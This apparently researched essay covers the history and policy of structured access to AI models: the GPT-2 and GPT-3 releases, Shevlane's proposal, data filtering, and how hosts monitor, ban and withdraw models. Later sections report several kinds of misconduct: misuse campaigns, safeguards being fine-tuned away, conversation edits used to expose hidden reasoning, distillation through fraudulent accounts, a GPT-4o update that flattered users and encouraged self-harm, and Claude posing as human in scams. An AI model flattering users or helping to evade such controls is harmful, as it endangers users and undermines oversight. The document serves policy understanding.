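# Structured Access to AI Systems: The Idea and Its Influence on Research and Policy

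## How were AI models shared before structured access had a name?

Structured access lets people use or study an artificial intelligence (AI) model through controlled interactions that limit misuse and prevent users from altering or copying the model. The developer usually keeps the model on its own servers. Toby Shevlane, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, named this arrangement in *Structured Access* (2022), but OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, had offered its language model GPT-3 on roughly these terms since June 2020. OpenAI adopted this approach after a public dispute over whether to publish an earlier model.

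### Weights, downloads and hosted models

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its predictions depend on numbers set during training, called weights or parameters. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose in order to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning often takes far less data and computing power than training a model from scratch. For instance, OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-2 model on Amazon reviews and could then use it to write reviews with a given star rating.

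In an open-weight release, the developer puts the model's weights online for anyone to download. In a hosted release, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and customers use the model through an application programming interface (API), which carries text from their software to the model and returns the model's output. Some developers also let customers fine-tune the model through the API without giving them the weights. Both kinds of release are common today, sometimes from the same company. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 as available only through an API or product, and the company's gpt-oss models, released in the same month of 2025, as open-weight. A developer can also host a model first and release its weights later. The Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, according to *Who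 Does Withholding Delay?* (2026).

The order matters because an open-weight release, unlike the other step, cannot be reversed. A developer can take down its own page, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines, repair flaws in them, or stop their owners from fine-tuning the safeguards away. Shevlane notes in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that the developer often does not know what people are doing with those copies. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, called the general pattern an "access ratchet", in which access to a technology can widen but usually cannot be narrowed again.

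With a hosted model, the developer can refuse a user, change the model or switch it off. OpenAI switched off the original GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, under the schedule in its *GPT-4 API general availability*, and software that requested one by its old name automatically received a successor. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a collection of machine-written text for linguists, missed the chance to sample the original GPT-3 and calls it "probably lost forever". Anyone can still run GPT-2, which is a year older. *Think Fast* (2026), which tested a line of models going back to 2019, could include GPT-2 but had to use a replacement for GPT-3.

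Changes to a hosted model can also be harder to notice than a shutdown. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced one of its hosted models with a revised version under the same API name. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) records the change as a warning to anyone who studies such services. Developers can also restrict what customers may do with a model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, even active customers will lose the ability to start new fine-tuning jobs in January 2027. Developers can use their control over hosted models to withdraw harmful capabilities, but also to withdraw models that researchers or businesses depend on.

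### GPT-2 and release in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs on almost any prompt. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would publish a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It held back the training data, the training code and the weights of the full model because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse or spam. OpenAI called the plan an experiment, conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped the delay would give the field time to discuss what to do about such systems.

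The plan drew criticism at once. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, did not say whether withholding the model was right, but objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, asked for full publication. Both sides were arguing about how much of the research to put online.

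In May 2019 OpenAI settled on two ways of sharing GPT-2. The first was staged release, in which it published larger versions one at a time and watched what people did with each. A version with 124 million parameters had come out in February, and versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November. The second was to let four research groups, at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, study the larger models before their public release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, mentions briefly, as a logistical detail, that some partners worked through a "secure sampling interface", which let them draw text from the model without holding its weights. This was a small-scale form of structured access, three years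 before the term was introduced.

Most of the report concerns misuse and detection. OpenAI's staff watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. The discussion had died down by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to understand little of the technology. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of news text from three versions of the model. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives the scores as 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest. Because the largest version scored only slightly higher than the one before it, OpenAI became more willing to release it.

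The Middlebury group fine-tuned GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing, including white supremacist and jihadist texts, and the resulting models produced consistent propaganda for each. OpenAI's best detector recognised the largest model's text about 95% of the time, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. Fine-tuning, which an attacker who holds the weights can also do, made detection harder. One simpler detector's accuracy fell from 83–85% to 76% after the researchers fine-tuned the model on Amazon reviews.

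It is unclear whether the staged release prevented any harm, because the evidence is equally consistent with the caution having worked and with GPT-2 having been too weak to be worth misusing. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such models grew more reliable, and it acknowledged that it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. It also did not fully control the delay, since others could reproduce the model. By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University published their version, partly to show how easy replication was. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

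Solaiman and colleagues noted in the report that producing convincing text in bulk with GPT-2 still took skill, and they expected this to tempt someone to build a public API for synthetic text. They called this a substantial threat because an easy interface would let people without that skill use the model. Seven months after the report, OpenAI itself released an API, though it restricted who could use it.

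### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Much of the debate over GPT-2 drew on ideas from computer security. OpenAI described its plan as "responsible disclosure", the security researchers' term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Opponents of the plan also borrowed from the field. The University of Washington team that built Grover, a generator of fake news, and Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, argued that defenders need access to the tools that attackers will use.

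Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether those lessons carry over to AI. They considered only whether publishing research that people could misuse leads to more misuse or less, and set aside the effects of open publication on science and the economy.

They argue that how much publication helps attackers depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. It most helps those skilled enough to use a result but unable to discover it themselves. The same two considerations apply to defenders, but it also matters how many people will work on a remedy, whether one exists, and how hard it is to distribute. Publishing software flaws tends to help defenders because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users.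 Publishing flaws in locks helps defenders less. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only full remedy was to replace the locks.

Shevlane and Dafoe think that the weaknesses AI misuse exploits are often hard to fix, like flaws in physical locks. In their example, criminals committed fraud by using synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which is useful and which nobody can patch. Software that detects fake voices would help only if someone screened ordinary calls, which would bring surveillance and false alarms. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this will happen more often than in computer security. Their argument, which they call preliminary,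 compares fields using examples rather than measurements, but it weakens the claim that openness is safer by default.

The remedies discussed in the paper matter as much to the history of structured access as its conclusion does. They all involve choosing what to hand over and to whom. A researcher can decide how much to publish, from the basic insight to detailed results, code, data, a trained model or an easy-to-use tool, and can share some of it only with fellow scientists.

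### GPT-3 and the sale of access

GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) stated that its text was harder to tell from human writing and that it could advance both harmful and beneficial uses. This time OpenAI set no schedule for releasing the weights. On 11 June it launched an API to GPT-3 models, its first commercial product (Vanian, *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, Fortune, 2020).

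OpenAI first offered GPT-3 as a private trial, and customers had to apply for access. The terms appear in the launch announcement by OpenAI (2020), which the company expanded that September. Any product built on GPT-3 had to pass a review before it went live. Reviewers asked who the end users were, how the applicant would deal with misuse, and above all how open-ended the product was. They worried more about a tool that let strangers generate unlimited text from any prompt than about one that kept to a single topic, capped the length of its output or had a person check the results. OpenAI said it would cut off customers whose products served harassment, deception or spam. Researchers had a separate programme, with tens of thousands of applicants and very few places, and OpenAI gave priority to work on fairness and representation.

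The company gave three reasons for not simply publishing the model. First, selling access would pay for its research. Second, few organisations could afford to run such large models, so a hosted service would make them available to small businesses. Third, nobody can foresee all the uses of a model, and the company could restrict access through an API if some uses proved harmful, whereas misuse of a published model is hard to prevent.

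The decision to host GPT-3 doesn't show how much the third reason, preventing misuse, mattered to OpenAI, because a company that only wanted to sell the use of the model would also have kept the weights. The product reviews are better evidence of concern about safety, since OpenAI turned away or delayed paying customers as a result, although a young company guarding its reputation might have done the same. OpenAI has never hidden that it had both motives, and it quoted its commercial and safety reasons together in a later comment to a US government agency on open model weights.

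### Publication norms and structured transparency

Meanwhile, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a body that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, continued the discussion that GPT-2 had started. They held a meeting in March 2019 and began a joint project that June to develop "publication norms", shared expectations about how to release research that others could misuse. The project led to the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which appeared in May 2021, eleven months after the GPT-3 API.

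Its six recommendations address researchers, their managers, and the conferences and journals that publish them. Researchers, for example, should discuss the likely consequences of their work and report how much computing it used. Conferences should send worrying papers to a separate panel, which might ask for redactions, a staged release, or sharing the code only with vetted people. The authors focused on publishing research and left product launches for later work, though they acknowledged that no clear line separates the two in AI.

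The website for Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* project lists several release options. One is an API that lets people use a system without seeing its workings and limits how often they can call it. Other entries cover trusted audiences and terms of use. The list therefore already included most of the parts of structured access, but as separate items, and nobody had yet argued that an interface should be the normal way to release a risky model.

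A second line of thought came from work on privacy. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) took up the term "structured transparency", which Eric Drexler had proposed. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who may learn what, when they may learn it, and how they may use it. The paper's simplest example is a bomb-sniffing dog, which shows whether a bag contains explosives and reveals nothing else about the contents. A secret ballot similarly lets everyone learn the result of an election without revealing how any individual voted.

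Such arrangements are hard to build because of what Trask and colleagues call the copy problem. Whoever receives a piece of information can usually do what they like with it, so an owner must either share it and accept the risk or keep it and lose the benefit. They propose letting others compute answers from the data without receiving a copy. For example, a hospital could let a researcher compute the average weight of newborns in a city while keeping the only copy of the records, and mathematical techniques could limit how much anyone could infer about a single patient from the answer. Trask and colleagues also warn that such tools can be used to enforce bad rules just as effectively as good ones.

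This clearly resembles a hosted model, and Shevlane later cited their paper as a related idea. But they wrote about medical records, electricity meters and credit scores, and their framework governs what people may learn. GPT-3's customers mostly wanted to use the model to get something done rather than learn how it worked.

By the middle of 2021, people working on publication norms had a vocabulary for deciding which papers, code and weights to release, and a leading developer had spent a year selling access to a model without releasing its weights. Nobody had yet explained when this arrangement was justified or what it required of the developer, which Shevlane set out to do in a 2022 chapter.

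## What does the structured access proposal say, and does its argument hold?

Shevlane wrote his chapter for an Oxford handbook on AI governance. He called the idea "structured capability access" in the first version, from January 2022, and shortened the name in a revision that April. Under his proposal, a developer offers outsiders "a controlled interaction with the AI system's capabilities" and limits how they can use, modify and reproduce the software. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available while still offering those that people can use safely.

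### Two kinds of control

Use controls limit who may use a model, for what purposes, and which of its capabilities they can reach. Some are built into the software. Shevlane gives the example of a GPT-3 chatbot that discusses only mathematics. GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so the developer inserts each user message into a template, a fixed passage that sets up a conversation about mathematics, and sends the whole text to the model. The user sees only the reply. GPT-3 can write about many other subjects, but the user can't easily get it to do so.

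Other use controls are procedural, meaning that people apply rules to users. One of Shevlane's examples is OpenAI's ban on using GPT-3 for targeted political advertising. Procedures can deal with cases that software handles badly. A software filter may be unable to tell from a persuasive paragraph which voters will receive it, but a reviewer who has asked the customer about the product may know.

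Both sorts of use control fail if users can get around them. Someone with GPT-3's weights could run the model without the mathematics template or an account that OpenAI could close. A developer therefore also needs modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering the software, copying it, or rebuilding it by studying how it behaves. Shevlane still favours letting users fine-tune a hosted model, provided they cannot use fine-tuning to escape the other limits.

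Securing a model's weights also protects the public from misuse only if the developer limits how the model is used. A company that guards its weights closely but sells unrestricted use to anyone has protected its property without making the public any safer. Commercial secrecy alone therefore doesn't meet the definition of structured access, even though the resulting hosted model looks much the same from outside.

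### Why lend a model instead of publishing it?

The debate on publication norms had treated models mainly as information, and asked how much of it to release. Shevlane starts from the fact that software is also something people use. His central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model is both information, which people can copy and learn from, and a tool, which people can use without possessing it or knowing how to build it.
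2. Handing over "how to" information does not separate good uses from bad ones, because there is no point at which the recipient knows enough for the good uses only.
3. Nobody can take information back after giving it away, and whoever has it can easily pass it on.
4. The owner of a tool can let others use it on conditions, watch what they do with it, and stop them.
5. So when a model has both valuable and dangerous uses, its developer should lend the tool and keep the information.

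The chapter's main illustration of premise 2 is DialoGPT, a conversational model from Microsoft. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained it on 147 million exchanges from the discussion site Reddit. They published the weights and training code for other researchers to build on, but withheld the decoder, the code that generates text, because the model occasionally produced toxic replies. A language model only assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a decoder chooses among them. Without a decoder, nobody could hold a conversation with DialoGPT, for research or any other purpose.

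But decoders are easy to write. In January 2020, about two months after the release, Microsoft began listing outsiders' decoders in the model's code repository. The project page, Microsoft's *DialoGPT* (2019), links to one that is ten lines long. Shevlane concludes that leaving out a component doesn't work, because the model is useless to everyone if nobody can replace the component, and everyone soon has the complete model if somebody can.

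DialoGPT is a convenient example for his argument because a decoder is probably about the easiest component to replace. But the dilemma would remain if Microsoft had withheld something harder to replace, such as the weights. That would have kept the toxic replies off other people's machines, but it would also have prevented most of the research that Microsoft published the model to encourage. Microsoft also offered a middle option, an invitation-only demonstration site with toxicity controls. This was structured access on a small scale, but anyone who could program could avoid the controls because the weights were already public.

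Shevlane does not count the staged release of GPT-2 as structured access, because OpenAI decided when to release each version but then had no say in what people did with their copies.

He finds a better model in biology. Laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which can check an order for dangerous sequences and refuse to fill it. The customer gets the use of the company's equipment without receiving it, so the company can judge each order separately. If the company sold the machines instead, it would have to make a single decision covering all the DNA a buyer might ever make.

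Premise 4 needs the qualification Shevlane gives in a footnote, that people learn something from using a tool. This matters a good deal for language models because their output is information. If a hosted model explains how to do something dangerous, the developer can close the user's account, but the user still has the explanation and can post it anywhere. Premise 3 applies to the explanation as well as to the weights, so the developer has to stop the model from giving it. Closing accounts works better against misuse that needs continual access to the model, such as generating a new spam message for every recipient.

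### Can a developer remove the harmful part before publishing?

Premise 2 is the boldest of the five, and later research has partly undermined it. The DialoGPT dilemma arises when a developer publishes a finished model with a piece left out. But a developer can instead publish a model trained so that it never learns the harmful material.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the rest on filtered data. They flagged suspect documents with a keyword list, and in one variant used a small classifier to review some of these and restore any that seemed harmless. The strictest filter removed between 8% and 10% of all documents. They measured the effect with multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but cover subjects,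 such as virology, close to what a weapon-maker would need to know.

The filtered models did poorly on these questions, and the team found no loss in unrelated abilities. It then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related text. The filtering remained effective for as many as 10,000 training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). Safeguards that developers add after the main training had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

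For this subject, there seems to be a middle point where people can download a generally useful model that is bad at one dangerous thing. It is less secure than the figure of 10,000 steps suggests. The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it with the question, as a search tool would. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined supplied documents with fine-tuning. The figure also comes from the team that built the models, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences of this general kind have tended to fail much sooner when other researchers attack them. It adds that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker would still have to find suitable training text, and it is unclear how difficult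 that would be.

Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that filtering can work when a developer removes text on an entire field of science or engineering, but does little to prevent simpler tendencies such as toxicity. DialoGPT fits this pattern, since it was still toxic at times after Zhang and colleagues had removed exchanges containing offensive phrases from its training data and excluded many Reddit forums likely to contain offensive material.

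Hacking is a harder case still, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. The company had removed cyber-related material from its training but kept general programming. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still did better than Moonshot's previous model. Premise 2 would not lead one to expect that Moonshot could hold back hacking relative to other uses. It did so, but only by a modest amount.

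*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, considers removing dual-use capabilities, those with both good and harmful applications, from a model altogether. It notes that the result could be useless to legitimate researchers. A virologist, for example, gains little from a model that knows nothing about viruses. A developer that hosts its model can instead keep the capability and choose who gets access to it.

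Premise 2 is therefore too strong as a general claim. It holds best where good and bad uses draw on the same knowledge, which is also where lending is most useful. Where a developer can remove a dangerous subject from a model without much loss to good uses, publishing the filtered model may be a reasonable alternative.

### Software on the user's machine or on the developer's servers?

The definition does not require the developer to host the model. Shevlane compares local deployment, in which the software runs on the user's own hardware, with cloud deployment, his term for hosting, and strongly favours the cloud.

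| Type of control | Local deployment | Cloud deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Use controls in the software | The user receives the limits together with the program and may be able to strip them out | The limits stay on the server, where the developer can change them or vary them between users |
| Procedural use controls | The developer can issue licences but struggles to enforce them | The developer can vet users, monitor them and close accounts |
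| Modification and reproduction controls | Fragile weights, encryption or special hardware may slow an attacker | The user never receives the weights, and quotas make it harder to rebuild the model from its outputs |

The three technical protections in the local column come from research on theft and piracy. Encryption designed for neural networks makes the weights unusable to anyone without the key. A developer can also tie a model to specific hardware so that a copy will not work properly elsewhere.

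Fragile weights are a less familiar idea. In *MimosaNet*, Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth (2019) found a way to rewrite a neural network so that it gives the same answers but breaks when someone changes its weights. They split some of the network's units into several smaller ones whose effects add up to the original, and added pairs of fake units that cancel each other out exactly, so that even a slight change to the weights upsets the balance. In their main test, random changes of 5% lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by no more than 0.2%. Changes of less than 1% reduced the rewritten network's accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing among ten possible answers.

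The network was far smaller than GPT-3, with 32 units in each of its inner layers, and its task was recognising handwritten digits. Szentannai and colleagues were also worried about a different threat, a thief who alters a stolen network to disguise its origin. Their method does not stop anyone from running an unaltered copy, so it could support structured access only if the original network already contained all the necessary limits on use.

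Protections for models that run on users' own devices were still weak in 2026. Casper and colleagues think that locking models to hardware and homomorphic encryption could each, at best, improve safety in niche applications. Homomorphic encryption would let a user run an encrypted model on inputs that only the developer can encrypt. Existing software can do this for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3 had. Developers could also split a model, putting some layers on the user's device and keeping the rest on a server. Attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small, and researchers do not yet know how large it has to be to stay secret.

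Shevlane's preference for the cloud has therefore held up well. But cloud access requires users to send their inputs to the developer, which some businesses and researchers will be reluctant to do, especially if the developer monitors use as he recommends.

### Acting before it is too late

In his companion post, Shevlane adds that hosting a model lets its developer partly escape the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, observed in 1980 that people can rarely predict the effects of a technology until it is in wide use, by which time it is hard to change. A developer that hosts its model can release it, watch what happens, and then withdraw it or narrow what it can do.

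In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after outside testing found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month and which OpenAI cannot recall.

Hosting deals with only part of the dilemma, however. A technology becomes hard to change when people depend on it, as well as when copies are everywhere, and a developer with thousands of business customers may hesitate to switch off a model even if doing so is technically simple. The developer also has to find out that something is wrong. Anyone who talked to GPT-4o could notice the flattery, but a user who is doing something illegal will not draw attention to it.

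### What else has to be true?

Even if a developer can control a model in all these ways, that control will prevent harm only if three further assumptions hold.

One assumption behind structured access is that the capability is scarce. If people can download an equally good model elsewhere, those the developer turns away will use that instead, and the restrictions will mostly inconvenience honest users. Shevlane and Dafoe had earlier made the same point about publishing research. Delaying access by some months may still be worthwhile if defenders use the time to prepare. The argument is strongest for the most advanced models and weakens as other developers catch up.

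The provider must also be able to recognise misuse. Readers raised this problem soon after a link to Shevlane's companion piece was posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. One comment warned that thorough monitoring could take a lot of labour, and that people with forbidden purposes have a strong incentive to hide them. A reply suggested that providers could automate much of the work, especially as AI improves, but conceded that queries and outputs "won't always give enough information".

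Krueger (2022), in *Structured access to AI capabilities*, likened detecting misuse to detecting fraud and thought it could become a serious problem with hundreds of thousands of users. If anything, the comparison understates the difficulty for AI providers. Banks can learn from the frauds they missed because customers report missing money. Someone who receives a machine-written scam usually doesn't know which model produced it, so the provider may never learn that it missed the misuse.

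*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) starts from the problem that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack might ask how a virus evades antibodies in exactly the same words, so a provider that knows nothing about the person asking can only help both or refuse both. The paper proposes verifying who users are and taking that into account, at some risk of surveillance and of shutting out researchers who lack the right credentials.

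OpenAI's product reviews for GPT-3 were an early, crude form of procedural control. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites the GPT-3 launch as an example of a blanket restriction, which also kept people from using harmless capabilities. The difficulty with dual-use requests suggests that procedural controls may have to be the main safeguard against some of the most worrying uses, rather than a supplement to filters and templates.

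The last assumption is that the provider deserves trust. It has to keep the weights secure, since anyone who stole them could use the model without any of the controls, and it has to enforce its rules against paying customers. It also writes the rules, and with GPT-3 nobody outside OpenAI had to approve them. Shevlane acknowledges the objection that this concentrates power in developers, and replies that structured access can be a way to carry out rules that governments make. Krueger largely accepts the reply but adds that restricting access seemed, at the time, to reduce transparency. The argument from tools and information shows that a provider can control use, but it gives no reason to think that a given provider will do so well.

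### What did Shevlane want developers to do next?

Shevlane regarded the GPT-3 service as an early and incomplete example of structured access. Outsiders had already learned a good deal by sending it inputs and reading the outputs, including how biased its answers were and how often they were true. OpenAI had since let users fine-tune the model and obtain embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent a piece of text. He wanted outsiders to have more access of this kind without the weights being released.

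One way is remote fine-tuning, in which users supply the examples and the developer trains the model and keeps the altered version on its own servers. Another is remote work on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations lead to its outputs. Researchers would submit code for the developer to run on the model and receive only the results, as in Trask and colleagues' hospital example. Shevlane also suggested special logins that give researchers more access than customers have, and access to versions of a model saved at earlier stages of training, so that outsiders could see how its abilities developed. He thought it was important to research how much a developer can reveal in these ways before an attacker could steal the model.

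A commenter on the Alignment Forum asked how much more all this would cost than simply publishing a model, and noted that OpenAI had evidently been able to afford an API. Nobody in the thread gave a figure. Another commenter wrote that good research tools are hard to build, that making them fit for the public takes even more effort, and that organisations may not want to share them. This commenter asked whether anyone could buy a subscription to Anthropic's interpretability tools.

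The cost objection is weaker for a company that already sells access than for a university group, which would have to pay for servers and monitoring without revenue from customers. One possible answer is the shared hosting body Shevlane imagines in the chapter, a "GitHub for structured access", named after the website where programmers store and share code. Developers could place their models with it instead of each building an interface. It might also help with trust if it were independent of the developers whose models it ran. In the companion post, he separately suggests that a neutral third party could take over decisions about which uses to allow.

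When a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked what would persuade developers to take part, Shevlane offered five ideas. Someone could build software that makes structured access easy to set up, or fund research into how easily attackers can steal a model through different kinds of interface. Some laboratories could set an example by going first. Supporters could campaign in public. A conference could accept papers that describe a model outsiders may now study, even if they report no scientific findings yet. A commenter liked the conference idea but doubted that campaigning would do much, since public demands for transparency had so far given companies little reason to change their products.

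None of these measures would oblige a developer to do anything, but Shevlane wrote that governments could eventually pass laws that forbid certain applications of AI and require developers to let outsiders study any model they deploy at scale.

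## How much control does a developer keep by hosting a model?

Shevlane expected that a developer hosting its model could monitor how people use it, block those who break the rules, withdraw capabilities that prove unsafe, stop users from building a copy, and choose who gets access. In 2022 there was little experience to check this against. There is now much more, but most of it is published by OpenAI and Anthropic, which choose which cases to publish and have an interest in looking vigilant.

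### Seeing misuse and stopping it

Hosts ban users in large numbers. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (*System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, July 2026).

The sixteenfold rise in a year is hard to interpret. Misuse may have grown, detection may have improved, or Anthropic may have had more users. Some of the new accounts probably belonged to people it had already banned. The later totals also cover every breach of its terms, including use from countries it does not serve, whereas the 2025 edition mentioned only breaches of its usage policy. The total also includes mistaken bans. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans.

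The figures for serious misuse are much smaller. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those it had enough information to analyse properly. OpenAI (2025) reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some that ran scams, hacked or spread covert propaganda.

Case studies are more informative than these totals because they show when the host stepped in. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator, whom the company links to state espionage, who used Claude at every stage of a hacking campaign. He and his associates targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Anthropic says it disrupted this operation,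 like every other one in the report, but the group had already taken the records by then.

Other misuse is hard to detect even when the host has the full text. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human. In two weeks its invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep chatting. The company's instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. In biology, Anthropic found two state-supported toxin research projects that could have led to medicines or weapons. Its filter let most of the work through because it was designed to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic eventually banned both accounts for evading its regional restrictions. It concluded that a filter cannot reliably judge intent in such technical fields, the dual-use problem that critics of structured access had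 raised.

Hosts sometimes depend on tips to detect misuse. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). A host may also see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that misuse is seldom confined to one platform and that the same people may use several AI models for different parts of a job.

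None of this shows how much misuse the hosts missed. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and credits their safeguards. The safeguards may be the reason, but attackers may also have preferred other models, or Anthropic may have missed them. To estimate a detection rate, someone would have to stage misuse without warning the monitoring team and count how much of it the team caught.

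So Shevlane's first expectation has partly held. A host can see and cut off misuse that the publisher of an open-weight model would never learn about. But the host often acts after the damage is done, and no one knows what share of misuse it catches.

### Taking a capability back

Of the forms of control a developer keeps by hosting a model, the power to withdraw features has proved the most reliable. Claude reasons through a problem in text before it answers, and that text is valuable to anyone training a rival model. Anthropic changed its service so that Claude now summarises the reasoning, which makes a stolen transcript less useful. With Fable 5.1, it also stopped new API accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation in ways that attackers had used to expose the reasoning. A developer could not have made either change after publishing the model's weights.

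The changes also affect honest customers who had good reasons to read the full reasoning or edit a conversation. The limit on editing applies only to new accounts, perhaps because Anthropic did not want to break existing customers' software. This is the difficulty noted earlier with technologies that people have come to depend on, though here it only narrowed the change. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company has also withdrawn an entire model, Mythos 5, which it restored to a set of US organisations after the government approved.

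However, a developer that withdraws access to a model cannot take back the answers users have already collected, and users with enough answers can train their own model on them.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Shevlane called the hostile form "model stealing" and proposed quotas against it. These quotas work only if the host can tell when thousands of accounts belong to the same user.

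Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. New accounts replaced those Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. In the same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models by new and better hidden methods, according to Defense One (2026).

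The practice continued despite publicity and bans. By September Anthropic had identified further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times the February total for all three companies. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. After Anthropic banned one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

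It is less clear whether distillation amounts to reproducing the model. Distillation does not give anyone the original weights. A White House memorandum in April said the copiers cannot match the full abilities of the American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the Chinese labs' gains "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not say precisely how large they were.

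Even a partial copy can undermine structured access, because Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained on its answers. Anthropic's own experiments suggest that such a model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the collected exchanges barely touch on those subjects, because general reasoning transfers.

Strong use controls gave some protection. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results. It then turned to an older Claude model and a model from another American company, both of which its staff thought were less protected. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it had never offered to the public.

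Most of the public detail comes from companies that say they are the victims, and Anthropic also uses the episode to argue for the export controls on computer chips that it has long supported. The US government has since made similar accusations. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. It said the campaigns had also targeted OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. China's embassy in Washington rejected the charge as an attack on the country's progress in AI, as reported in CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

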